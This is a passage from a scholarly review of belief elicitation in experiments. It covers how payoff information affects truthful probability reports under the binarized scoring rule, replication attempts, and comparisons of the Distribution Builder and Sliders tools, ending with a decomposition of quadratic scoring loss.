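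### What happens when subjects see the payoffs

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked whether the incentives of the binarized rule make people more truthful. The 299 students in their Pittsburgh laboratory experiment all had the same task and payment rule, and the groups differed only in what they learned about the payoffs.

In each of ten rounds, a subject saw a Red urn and a Blue urn and read the chance that the Red urn had been selected: 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in 10. She reported that chance with a slider, then saw two balls drawn one at a time from the selected urn and revised her report after each. The prize was $8, and one report from each of two rounds counted for payment. Danz and colleagues concentrate on the first report in each round, for which the subject only had to repeat the number on the screen. They call this report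 false if it differed at all from that number.

The experimenters told every group that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The Information group also read how the rule worked, saw the two chances of winning for any slider position they tried, and learned after each round what chances they had earned. The Calculator group had all of this and a tool that worked out the overall chance. The No Information group got only the assurance and could ask for the details after the session, which one of its 60 members did. The Feedback group started the same way as the No Information group but saw the chances they had earned at the end of each round. The Description group read about the two random numbers but saw no figures.

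| Group | False first reports | When the stated chance was 50% | When it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.1% | 25.5% | 40.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |

People who could see exactly what each report would earn (the Information group) were about twice as likely to misreport as people who could not (the No Information group). Half of the No Information group reported the stated chance in all ten rounds, compared with 15 per cent of the Information group. Small slips with the slider don't explain the Information group's high rate, because when Danz and colleagues ignore errors of up to five points, 40.6 per cent of the group's reports for stated chances other than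 50 are still false.

Many of the false reports were too close to 50 per cent. When the stated chance was not 50 per cent, 28.3 per cent of the Information group's reports lay between the stated chance and the middle of the scale, and 17.2 per cent lay between the stated chance and the nearer end. That difference is not quite significant (p = 0.058). The comparison between groups is more convincing, because only 5.8 per cent of the No Information group's reports moved towards the middle (p < 0.001). One participant explained that an answer of 50 gave a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Subjects' risk attitudes, measured at the end, did not predict who misreported. This fits the theory that the binarized rule removes the effect of risk aversion, but removing that effect did not stop subjects from reporting too close to 50 per cent.

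Danz and colleagues estimate how much each of three causes contributed to the false reports for stated chances other than 50 per cent. The No Information group's rate of 20.3 per cent is 38 per cent of the Information group's 52.8, so they attribute that share to the task itself, for example to confusion. They attribute 25 per cent to a failure to combine the two chances of winning, because the calculator removed about that much. They attribute the remaining 37 per cent to other features of the incentives, such as a wish to hedge against either outcome. The 25 per cent is uncertain, since the calculator's effect is only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The calculator also asked subjects to enter their true belief first, which may have reminded some of them of the number they were supposed to report.

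Feedback made participants less truthful. The Feedback group's rate of false reports started at the No Information level and rose as its members saw what their reports had earned. In the last two rounds, when the stated chance was not 50, 8.7 per cent of reports had moved towards the middle and 27.5 per cent towards the nearer extreme. These figures, from Danz and colleagues' own breakdown, do not support their description of the change as growing bias towards the centre.

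The strongest evidence against the incentives comes from a variant with no question about beliefs. Danz and colleagues offered 162 other participants eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, with the same chances as the binarized rule. They told participants the probability that the red ticket would count and asked them to choose a pair. When that probability was 20 per cent, 50.6 per cent chose a pair closer to the middle than the one with the best overall chance of winning, and 19.8 per cent chose one closer to the nearer extreme. When it was 30 per cent, the figures were 38.3 and 18.5 per cent. In both cases, most participants did not choose the pair that the theory predicts. They had not been told that one choice was best, and they were not asked to report a probability, so they could not just repeat the one they had been given.

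The quadratic rule has the same problem as the binarized rule. In an online experiment with 60 people in each group, giving subjects information about the quadratic rule's payoffs raised the share of false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 per cent.

Withholding the payoffs therefore gave the most accurate data, and the Description group did nearly as well. But subjects who do not know how their reports affect their chances of winning cannot be motivated by those chances to tell the truth. They may report truthfully because the experimenter assured them that it is in their interest, or because repeating a number is the obvious thing to do. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending what they call a black box to researchers who pride themselves on using incentives.

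### Attempts to repeat the result

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the data from the original laboratory sessions and found the same bias towards the centre. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it cannot show whether other people would behave the same way.

In *Replication*, a study registered in September 2025, Lehmann (2025) planned to collect new data by asking people at a conference to predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, whose chances anyone can calculate. One group would receive information about the payoffs and the other would not. He hoped for 140 participants, but the registry records no results and a final sample of eight, which is too few people across two groups to settle the question.

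Healy and Kagel offer the most serious challenge. They had subjects answer eleven questions both alone and in pairs, in either order. Each pair discussed the questions in a chat window and had to agree on each answer. The chats showed what people said they believed before they entered a number. Each subject was assigned to one of three conditions: the binarized rule, no payoff information, or a price list. The price list sets out the choices behind the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method in 100 rows. In each row, the subject chooses between a bet on the event and a ticket with a known chance of winning, which rises by one percentage point per row.

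People who worked alone made few mistakes on the easy questions. When the chance of a red draw from a jar was 12 in 20, 96.6 per cent reported 60 under the binarized rule, compared with 92.1 per cent without payoff information. For a coin toss, 84.8 per cent reported 50 under the binarized rule, and 93.7 per cent did so without the information. Healy and Kagel conclude that hiding the payoffs is unnecessary.

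These two questions are a mild test, however, because a pull towards the middle cannot move a report of 50 and can move a report of 60 by only ten points. Danz and colleagues found the most false reports at 20, 30, 70 and 80. The coin toss can be compared more fairly with their 50 per cent rounds. About 15 per cent of Healy and Kagel's subjects got it wrong under the binarized rule, compared with 24.6 per cent of the Information group in Pittsburgh, so something other than the stated chance must also differ between the experiments.

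Healy and Kagel suspect that the screen design helps explain the Pittsburgh result. Subjects there clicked on a slider, which makes exact answers harder, and the stated chance may have been easy to overlook. In Healy and Kagel's online version, which had about 100 people in each of five groups, subjects typed their answers, and they conclude that the results are sensitive to the interface. They ask readers not to say that the original finding fails to replicate, because their version also changed the participants, the instructions and the scale of the payoffs. The slider cannot be the whole explanation, since every group in Pittsburgh used it and the No Information group misreported much less. Perhaps the payoff figures distract people more when the stated chance is hard to see.

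Healy and Kagel also paid 60 people by a rule that rewards lying. Under this linear rule, the chance of winning is r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. A subject who believes that red has a 60 per cent chance and says so wins with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Reporting 100 would raise this to 0.60. Yet 89.8 per cent of the people who worked alone reported 60, and so did every pair. This result is a reason to doubt tests that use stated chances to show that a payment rule works, because a good rule and a bad one produced almost the same answers. Most people apparently repeat a number they have just read unless something discourages them.

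### Comparisons with simply asking

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tested whether incentives improve reports from a more varied group than students. They recruited 470 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group received a flat 20 cents for each part of the task. The others could win 40 cents under either the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method or the binarized rule. Knowing the Pittsburgh results, the researchers explained how each rule worked but limited the number of figures they gave.

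The first part asked about five random events, such as the roll of a die.

| Payment | Reports exactly equal to the true chance | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 59.5% | 11.3 |
| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak | 53.6% | 12.8 |
| Binarized rule | 61.6% | 11.3 |

None of the differences between the payment methods was significant, and the differences between people were much larger. In the flat-fee group, people who did badly on an earlier probability quiz were about 43 percentage points less likely to give an exact answer than people who did well, with attention and education held constant. No payment rule can make someone report a probability that she cannot work out, so Burdea and Woon call the reports accurate or inaccurate and do not claim to know whether they were truthful.

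They conclude that both incentives helped people without a college degree, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. After they adjust for the number of comparisons, the binarized rule significantly raises the share of exact answers in this group but does not significantly reduce the size of errors. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method significantly reduces the size of errors but does not significantly raise the share of exact answers.

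The same researchers and a third colleague reached a more negative conclusion in a later online study, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026). Errors were larger under the binarized rule than when people stated their beliefs without incentives. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method also reduced accuracy, but by less. Skill with probabilities helped people avoid errors under that method but not under the binarized rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the blog of the research centre that published the study, reports that people who found the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method difficult often tried harder and became more accurate, which did not happen with the binarized rule.

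The two online studies' results on the binarized rule differ, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. Burdea and Woon estimate that the rule made almost no difference to the average error, with a margin of about three percentage points either way, so they could have missed a modest increase in error. Incentives did not clearly improve average accuracy in either study, and they required more time and effort from subjects, so researchers who want to know the probability that people attach to a die roll may as well ask them without offering incentives.

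### Using known chances to correct other reports

*A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans, van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2009) proposed using known chances to correct distorted reports. The subject first reports probabilities for events whose chances she knows, under the same payment rule that the researcher will use later. The researcher fits a curve relating her reports to the known chances. She then reports on natural events, such as tomorrow's weather, and the researcher uses the curve to find the known chance for which she would have given the same report. If she reported a known 0.80 as 0.70, the researcher takes a report of 0.70 for rain to mean a belief of 0.80.

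The mathematics of the quadratic rule shows where such a curve could come from. A subject with belief p and utility function u chooses the report r that maximises

p · u(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) · u(1 − r²).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

p(1 − r) · u′(1 − (1 − r)²) = (1 − p)r · u′(1 − r²).

If u is the logarithm, so that u′(x) = 1/x, this becomes

p / (1 − p) = r²(2 − r) / [(1 − r)²(1 + r)].

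Solving for r yields the following reports.

| Known chance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The method is appealing because the researcher can trace the curve directly from the subject's practice reports, without knowing the utility function. In principle, it also removes distortions unrelated to risk, if they are the same for known chances and for natural events.

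Let f(p) be a subject's report when she knows the chance is p, and g(p) her report when p is her own belief about a natural event. The correction turns her report into f⁻¹(g(p)), which equals p only if f and g agree. Suppose f is the curve in the table. A subject who thinks rain has a 70 per cent chance might report 0.70 because she has forgotten the payoffs, and the correction would change her honest report to 0.80. Another subject thinks the chance of rain is 0.80 but reports 0.65, because her unease about an unfamiliar event makes her more cautious than she was with the known chances. The correction gives 0.74, which is closer to her belief but still too low.

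Nobody can compare f and g directly, because that would require knowing the belief about rain, but the experiments provide some indirect evidence. In Pittsburgh, payoff information made answers of exactly 50 per cent more common, by a similar amount whether subjects only had to repeat the stated chance or had to update it after seeing a ball. This suggests that a distortion found with stated chances can also occur with beliefs that people form themselves, at least when both concern the same urns.

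Other results suggest the opposite. Burdea and Woon's payment methods made no significant difference to average accuracy for known chances. But when the same people judged whether statements about history and politics were true, the share of answers at exactly 50 was 8.5 percentage points lower under the binarized rule than under the flat fee. It was 13.8 points lower when they judged whether another participant had got the statements right. A curve fitted to the known chances would have missed this effect. Healy and Kagel's pairs also behaved differently when they were unsure. Under the binarized rule, their chats show them experimenting with the payoff calculator on 3 of 244 easy questions with a correct answer, 14 of 244 hard ones, and 12 of 183 questions about their own beliefs. If people start looking at payoffs only when they don't know the answer, a question about a known chance will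 not detect this habit.

Even if one curve governs both kinds of report, using it to infer beliefs from reports can magnify small errors. Danz and colleagues modelled each report as a weighted average of the stated chance and 50 per cent. They estimated the weight on 50 per cent at 0.289 for stated chances of 20 and 80 per cent, and at 0.149 for 30 and 70 per cent. On those estimates, the average report is 71 per cent when the stated chance is 80 per cent, and 67 per cent when it is 70 per cent. A ten-point difference in belief becomes a difference of about four points in the reports, so a one-point error in a report becomes an error of more than two points in the corrected belief.

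An average curve would also distort the answers of people who reported the stated chance exactly. A separate curve for each subject avoids that problem but requires many practice reports from everyone. It cannot work for a subject who always answers 50, because her curve is flat and a report of 50 could reflect any belief. Danz and colleagues add that such corrections assume people hold exact probabilities.

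### What a known chance can and cannot reveal

The results under the linear rule support the objection from Schlag and colleagues that the task is trivial, since people passed the test even though the rule gave them an incentive to fail it. But the objection applies mainly to good results. More than half of the Information group's reports on the less central chances were false, and the ease of the question makes that result worse for the payment rule. Healy and Kagel reply that a question can be so easy that people suspect a trick. Such suspicion should also have affected the No Information group, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups unless the payoff figures made the question look more suspicious.

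Questions that require calculation avoid this objection, but subjects make many mistakes on them. Danz and colleagues' subjects reported the exact Bayesian probability 84.5 per cent of the time when a ball made the answer 0 or 100, but only 6.9 per cent of the time when the balls left the answer uncertain. To study the uncertain cases, the researchers had to count only reports more than 15 points away from the right answer, which made up 33 per cent of the Information group's reports and between 25 and 28 per cent in most of the other conditions. After one draw from an urn, more than half of the answers from Healy and Kagel's pairs were wrong in every condition, and after two draws more than nine in ten were. The pairs' chats suggest that confusion explains most of these errors and that few pairs were deliberately misreporting.

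It remains unclear whether people treat known probabilities like their own hunches. To test this, Danz and colleagues asked students who had competed at adding numbers how likely they were to have ranked first in a group of four. Without payoff information, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women with the same performance. With it, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. The researchers take this as evidence that payoff information hid a real difference in confidence. They tried to reconstruct the hidden gap from the distorted reports but could not.

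However, the experiment had only 142 men and women. The two gaps differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The difference is in the direction expected from the urn experiment, but it does not establish that the same distortion affects beliefs people bring to an experiment.

The linear rule strongly supports Schlag and colleagues' caution that recovering induced probabilities may not be enough. They also argue that a good method must at least recover them. This is a sensible working requirement, since there is little reason to trust a method with people's own beliefs if it distorts their reports of probabilities they have been shown. But it assumes that the same distortion occurs in both cases, and the evidence for that is at best suggestive.

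## Experiments in which subjects learn a distribution from a sample

In some experiments, subjects see a series of numbers one at a time and then report how they were distributed. Unlike subjects who copy a graph, they can't look at the answer while they report it. They have to notice how often each value comes up, remember it and form an overall impression. People form many everyday beliefs this way, such as a commuter's idea of how long the bus takes. The experimenter still knows the right answer, having chosen the numbers.

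However, the score mixes belief errors with reporting errors, as it did when subjects had to calculate a probability. A subject who reports too few low numbers may have forgotten some, or remembered them but entered them incorrectly.

### Drawing a future sample or answering questions about it

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, asked 619 adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine a huge bag of ping-pong balls, each marked with a number from 1 to 10. The subjects then saw a hundred numbers for 600 milliseconds each. Next, they imagined that someone put the balls back and drew another hundred, and they described this new sample. They received a flat fee regardless of accuracy.

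Each person saw one of six distributions, in one of two random orders, and then reported in one of five ways. One group drew a histogram by clicking buttons to place 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Another group imagined the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and gave the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. Two more groups estimated the mean. The instructions for one group used the word "mean" and those for the other used "average". The last group gave a lower and an upper bound for a single ball, each with 90 per cent certainty.

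The researchers could calculate the seven positions in the line, the mean and the two bounds from the histograms, so they compared the methods on all ten measures. A new sample would not match the first exactly, but simulated new samples gave the same statistics after rounding, so the researchers used the first sample as the benchmark.

The table compares the histograms with the direct questions about the seven positions.

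| | Histogram | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, on the scale from 1 to 10 | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by three or more | 11% | 33% |

The histogram group had smaller individual errors on all ten measures. Errors from direct questions were larger by between 56 per cent, for the lower bound, and 302 per cent, for the highest ball. Direct questions also led to ranges that were too narrow. Ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the balls contained 48 per cent when the researchers built them from the answers about positions, compared with 82 per cent for the histograms.

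Part of this advantage probably arises because the histogram group had less arithmetic to do. Someone with a good impression of the numbers may still struggle to say what the 26th ball in an imaginary line would be. About 60 per cent of the people who answered the seven questions gave a lower value for a later ball than for an earlier one, although the line ran from smallest to largest. A histogram cannot contain this mistake. When Goldstein and Rothschild dropped those people, the remaining individual errors were still 26 per cent larger than the histogram group's, but the averages across people were equally accurate. Dropping confused respondents from only one group favours the questions, so the remaining difference in individual errors is good evidence for the histogram.

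The order of the numbers also mattered less with the histogram. The average answer about a position differed between the two orders by 1.2 units with questions and by 0.4 with histograms. However, each combination of distribution, order and method had only about ten people. Noisier answers would make the averages of two such small groups differ more even if order had no effect.

Goldstein and Rothschild think that people remembered the numbers fairly well and that the questions distorted what they remembered. They considered whether drawing a histogram might instead make up for a poor memory, but doubted that it could do this on ten measures at once. This argument is weaker than it seems, because all ten measures come from the same drawing. If drawing helps people remember the sample, all ten should improve together. Goldstein and Rothschild themselves suggest that placing 100 balls to draw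 the histogram may make people search their memories beyond the most common values. In that case, the tool would improve the belief as well as record it.

*Eliciting Expectations* (2024) reports a similar result for percentage changes, such as returns on an investment. Participants who built a full distribution gave more accurate means and volatilities than participants who answered direct questions. When asked directly for the mean, participants gave noisy answers that were much too high. But with either method, they accurately reported how two distributions differed in mean and volatility, so researchers who need only such comparisons may not need to elicit full distributions.

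### Distribution Builder and Sliders

Goldstein and Rothschild's histogram tool was a simplified version of Distribution Builder, which Goldstein had created with Bill Sharpe and Phil Blythe in 2000. According to Decision Science News' *Build your own distribution builders*, it is a digital form of a method that Kabus had used with poker chips. Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment compared drawing with answering questions, but not one drawing tool with another.

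*Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared Distribution Builder with Sliders in ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants. In Distribution Builder, subjects add balls to bins one at a time. In Sliders, they set one slider for each bin, as illustrated in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2019). Both tools require subjects to divide 100 per cent of the probability among the bins. Hu and Simmons did not test Distribution Builder against Click-and-Drag, so it remains unknown which of those two performs better.

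The article's supplement and an earlier poster, Hu and Simmons's *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?* (2020), describe the tasks.

| Study | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,276 | Recall the fuel economy of 50 cars |
| 2 | 974 | Recall a sample twice, once with each tool |
| 3 | 1,588 | Recall two different samples, one with each tool |
| 4 | 1,573 | Recall the fuel economy of 50 cars, using equal or unequal bins |
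| 5 | 1,536 | Recall COVID-19 testing rates in 20 US states |
| 6 | 1,905 | Recall 50 heart rates and 50 mile times, presented as such or as random numbers |
| 7 | 1,564 | Answer four questions that each have one correct answer |
| 8 and 9 | 1,162 and 1,185 | Report beliefs, which the researchers compare with the subject's own statements |
| 10 | 1,790 | Recall the "danceability" scores of 50 songs, with the sliders in normal or reverse order |

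The main measure in the recall studies was average absolute error, which is the absolute difference between the reported and true number of items in each bin, averaged over the bins. The researchers also calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest value of |Rⱼ − Tⱼ| over all bins j, where Rⱼ and Tⱼ are the shares of the report and the target in bins 1 to j.

The two measures can disagree. In this invented example, the target has ten balls in every bin.

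| Bin | Target | Jagged report | Low report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average absolute error | | 4 | 4 |
| Largest gap between running totals | | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both reports have the same average absolute error. In the jagged report, each surplus offsets a neighbouring shortage, so the running total stays close to the target's. In the low report, the surpluses accumulate, and the running total reaches 30 of the 50 balls by the second bin, compared with 20 in the target. The second measure is therefore useful for detecting a tool that shifts reports towards one end of the scale.

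### How the two tools compared

The table gives average absolute errors from five of the recall studies and, for comparison, the error of a flat report, which has the same number in every bin. The Study 6 figures are for numbers presented as heart rates and mile times. A right-skewed target has most of its items at the low end and a long tail towards high values, and a left-skewed target is the reverse.

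| Study and target | Distribution Builder | Sliders | Flat report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right-skewed | 3.43 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| 1, left-skewed | 3.43 | 3.66 | 4.16 |
| 1, symmetric | 2.85 | 3.16 | 4.73 |
| 2, right-skewed | 2.51 | 2.45 | 2.78 |
| 2, left-skewed | 2.68 | 2.97 | 2.78 |
| 3, right-skewed | 2.42 | 2.59 | 2.78 |
| 3, left-skewed | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| 5, right-skewed | 1.59 | 1.73 | 1.60 |
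| 5, symmetric | 1.68 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 6, right-skewed | 2.42 | 2.61 | 2.78 |
| 6, left-skewed | 2.55 | 2.86 | 2.78 |

Distribution Builder users made smaller errors on nine of these eleven targets, and the two exceptions were right-skewed. The method's overall advantage was significant in Studies 2, 3, 5 and 6, but not in Studies 1 and 4. In the supplement, Hu and Simmons report a similar pattern for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. On that measure, Sliders users did significantly better on right-skewed targets in Studies 1 and 2.

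The differences are small. On the left-skewed targets in Study 6, which had eight bins, Distribution Builder users put about 10 of the 50 items in the wrong bins and Sliders users about 11. Both groups made many errors that had nothing to do with the choice of tool. On the symmetric target in Study 5, they would have halved their errors by putting the same number of items in every bin.

People improved with practice in Studies 2 and 3, doing better with whichever tool they used second. Hu and Simmons balanced the order, so practice doesn't favour either tool in the combined results. But on first attempts alone in Study 2, with the two shapes weighted equally, the average errors were almost identical, at 2.78 for Distribution Builder and 2.80 for Sliders. In Study 3, Distribution Builder was ahead on first attempts too.

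Adding balls one by one in Distribution Builder is slow, so less patient people might drop out and leave a more careful group. In Study 1, 34 people dropped out after being assigned to Distribution Builder and 19 after being assigned to Sliders. In Study 6, however, 24 people dropped out of each group, and Distribution Builder still did better on every target. Selective dropout therefore seems unlikely to explain the overall result.

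### Why right-skewed targets were an exception

Hu and Simmons recorded which bin each person filled first. Sliders users began at the low end more often than Distribution Builder users did. For example, when the bins in Study 4 were equal and the target was right-skewed, 81 per cent of Sliders users started in one of the two lowest bins, compared with 67 per cent of Distribution Builder users. Hu and Simmons argue that people who start there put too much in the first bins. That mistake reduces accuracy less when most of the target's items are in those bins.

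In Study 10, the researchers tested this by reversing the order of the sliders for some participants. The table gives the mean of the reported distributions and, in brackets, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the target.

| Target | True mean | Distribution Builder | Sliders | Reversed Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-skewed | 67.0 | 69.1 (0.20) | 68.9 (0.20) | 69.9 (0.23) |
| Left-skewed | 79.0 | 77.2 (0.19) | 76.4 (0.22) | 77.7 (0.18) |

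With the sliders in their normal order, Sliders users were about as accurate as Distribution Builder users on the right-skewed target and significantly less accurate on the left-skewed one. Reversing the order of the sliders reversed this pattern and raised the reported mean by about a point for both targets, so the error depends on where the bins appear on the screen, not on the size of the numbers.

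This is strong evidence that position matters, but weaker evidence that starting in the wrong place is the cause. In a supplementary experiment with 1,183 people, Hu and Simmons told half of them to begin with the bin they thought contained the most numbers. Most complied, and the share of Sliders users who started in the first bin fell from 57 to 12 per cent. If the starting point explained the difference between the tools, that difference should have shrunk noticeably, but it went from 0.24 to 0.20, which was not a significant change.

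The instruction also made everyone less accurate. People who followed it put an average of 34 per cent of the items in their fullest bin. The average was 26 per cent without the instruction, and the target's fullest bin held 22 per cent. The instruction therefore replaced one distortion with another, and the experiment does not rule out the starting-point explanation. It does show that telling people where to begin is not enough to fix Sliders.

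### Questions with one correct answer

In Study 7, participants answered questions about a weight, an age, a temperature and a walking time. They saw no sample and had to rely on what they knew or could guess. Each question had a single correct answer rather than a target distribution, so Hu and Simmons measured accuracy as the percentage of probability that participants assigned to the correct bin. The correct answer lay in a low bin for some participants and in the middle for others.

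When the correct bin was low, Distribution Builder users put 33.1 per cent in it and Sliders users put 31.9 per cent. When it was in the middle, they put in 29.0 and 26.5 per cent respectively. Distribution Builder's overall advantage of 1.85 percentage points was statistically significant but small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

This measure rewards confidence in a correct belief, so a participant who is honestly unsure gets a low score. The average share in the bin given the most weight was about the same with both tools, so Distribution Builder users did not score higher simply by putting more there. But their distributions were somewhat narrower, significantly so in five of the eight comparisons. This could explain part of their advantage even if their reports did not reflect their beliefs more faithfully.

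### Comparisons with participants' own confidence

Studies 8 and 9 used the participants' own beliefs as the benchmark. In Study 8, participants answered four two-option questions about their preferences and behaviour. For two of these questions, they reported a distribution for the percentage of all respondents who would choose a particular option. They then predicted which option most people would choose and stated how confident they were. They received 20 cents for each question and could bet any part of it on their prediction, doubling the amount they bet if they were right.

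Suppose a participant predicts that most people prefer tea and says she is 80 per cent confident. Her distribution has 65 per cent of its probability on the half of the scale where tea has a majority, so it implies 65 per cent confidence, a difference of 15 points. Hu and Simmons treat a smaller difference as greater accuracy.

They found that Distribution Builder was more accurate by this standard too. They later repeated the procedure of Study 8 with 2,891 people to test whether vertical sliders would work better than the usual horizontal ones. The average difference was 19.5 points with Distribution Builder, 22.2 with horizontal sliders and 23.4 with vertical ones. The reported distribution did not favour the option that the participant predicted in 20 per cent of cases with Distribution Builder and 27 per cent with horizontal sliders.

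The bets provided weaker evidence. Their correlation with the confidence implied by the distribution was 0.14 for Distribution Builder, 0.11 for horizontal sliders and 0.05 for vertical sliders. Only the vertical sliders did significantly worse than Distribution Builder.

Stated confidence is itself a report and can contain reporting error. Participants also stated it after building the distribution, and building it may have changed their confidence. Hu (2024), in *The Psychology of Belief Distributions*, found that building a distribution makes people more overconfident, because they tend to assign probabilities in ways that reinforce what they already think. If one tool changes confidence more than the other, the tools are compared against different benchmarks, and the comparison is unfair.

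Distribution Builder thus did better overall on all three benchmarks (samples, correct answers and stated confidence), so its advantage is less likely to come from something peculiar to memorising numbers.

### When a more accurate report is a more faithful one

Participants are assigned to the tools at random, so both groups should remember the sample equally well on average, and any remaining difference in errors should come from the tools. Concluding that the tool with the smaller errors records beliefs better requires a further assumption.

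For a single bin, let m be the belief error, which here includes mistakes of memory, and let e be the reporting error. The report misses the target by m + e, and the square of this is

(m + e)² = m² + e² + 2me.

If the tool does not affect what people remember, m² has the same average in both groups and cancels when the groups are compared. The researcher wants to compare e², but the last term biases the comparison unless its average is also the same for both tools. It would be the same if reporting errors averaged zero and were unrelated to memory errors. If a tool shifts reports in the opposite direction to the memory error, the last term is negative and the tool looks better than it is. Average absolute error has the same problem.

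Study 1 may contain an example. The mean of the right-skewed sample was 21.7 miles per gallon. Distribution Builder users reported a mean of 24.1 and Sliders users 23.1. If people in both groups actually believed it was 24.1, perhaps because their memories had drifted towards the middle of the scale, then Distribution Builder recorded the average belief perfectly and Sliders lowered it by one, even though Sliders came closer to the sample's mean. The same data would also fit if people believed the mean was 23.1, in which case Sliders recorded the average belief perfectly.

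Using both left- and right-skewed targets helps with this problem. If memories drift towards the middle, they are too high for one shape and too low for the other, so a tool that always lowers reports should improve accuracy for one shape and reduce it for the other. Studies 2, 3 and 6 used both shapes, and in each, Distribution Builder was more accurate when the results for the two shapes were combined. This is better evidence of faithful reporting than greater accuracy on a single shape.

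The reversed sliders provide the clearest evidence of reporting error, because the evidence does not depend on knowing what participants believed. Participants saw the same numbers and were randomly assigned to one of two slider orders, so the two groups should have had the same beliefs on average. Their reports differed by about a point, which means at least one order must have distorted the reports. The comparison cannot show how far either group's reports were from its beliefs.

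A comparison between tools also misses any reporting error they share. In Study 4, some participants recalled a symmetric sample with a mean of 28 miles per gallon. With equal bins, they reported a mean of 26.1 in Distribution Builder and 25.5 in Sliders. With unequal bins, the means were 32.1 and 31.6. Changing the bins moved the reported mean by about six miles per gallon, while changing the tool moved it by less than one. A poor choice of bins could therefore badly distort reports even in the better tool.

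The remaining difficulty is that the tool might change what people remember, as Goldstein and Rothschild suggested. Hu and Simmons tested a related idea, that adding balls one at a time makes people think more carefully. They had 976 people recall movie ratings without an incentive, then offered them up to a dollar for an accurate revision. If Sliders users had been less accurate because they thought less, the offer should have helped them more. The offer reduced the average error by 0.10 in both groups. But participants revised answers that were already on the screen, and fewer than half changed anything, so this was a weak test of whether a tool affects the first attempt to remember.

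An experiment could test this more directly by letting half of the participants see the numbers while they report. If Distribution Builder's advantage disappeared for them, its effect on memory would be the likely explanation. If it stayed the same size, there would be better reason to think that the tool helps people report what they believe.

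## What a score against a realised outcome measures

In the memory experiments, the researchers knew the right distribution because they had chosen the numbers themselves. Nobody knows the right distribution for tomorrow's weather, so researchers score a subject's forecast against what happens. That score depends on what the subject believed, what she entered and the outcome, and some algebra shows how the three combine.

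### The four parts of an expected loss

Suppose an event has a true chance p, the subject believes its probability is b, and she reports r. Her quadratic loss is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. This is one minus the quadratic score from earlier, so a lower loss is better. On average she loses

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The belief does not appear in this formula. To bring it in, split the gap between report and chance into reporting error and belief error, r − p = (r − b) + (b − p), and multiply out the square:

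expected loss = (r − b)² + (b − p)² + 2(r − b)(b − p) + p(1 − p).

A test of an elicitation method is meant to measure (r − b)², the squared reporting error. The other three terms make that error harder to isolate. The table shows all four terms for an event with a true chance of 0.6 and a subject who believes the chance is 0.9. One interface records her belief as 0.9, and another lowers her report to 0.7.

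| Term | Name | Faithful report, 0.9 | Distorted report, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r − b)² | Squared reporting error | 0 | 0.04 |
| (b − p)² | Squared belief error | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2(r − b)(b − p) | Cross term | 0 | −0.12 |
| p(1 − p) | Uncertainty of the event | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sum | Expected loss | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The unfaithful interface scores better. Its reporting error adds 0.04 to the loss, but the cross term subtracts 0.12 because the error moves the report towards the truth. Any report between 0.3 and 0.9 would score better than the faithful one here.

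The quadratic rule is still proper. A subject who believes the chance is 0.9 expects to lose 0.09 if she reports 0.9 and 0.13 if she reports 0.7. The researcher's average depends on the true chance instead, so the report that gives the best average is the same as the subject's best report only when her belief is correct.

The cross term can also make a reporting error look larger than it is. Suppose the true chance is 0.9, the subject believes 0.7, and the interface lowers her report to 0.6. The squared reporting error is only 0.01, but the expected loss rises by 0.05 because her belief was already too low and the report is even further from the true chance.

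### When a difference between interfaces reveals reporting error

A researcher comparing two interfaces on the same events can ignore p(1 − p) because it is the same for both. If participants are randomly assigned and similar people finish the task in each group, the squared belief errors also cancel, as they did in the memory experiments.

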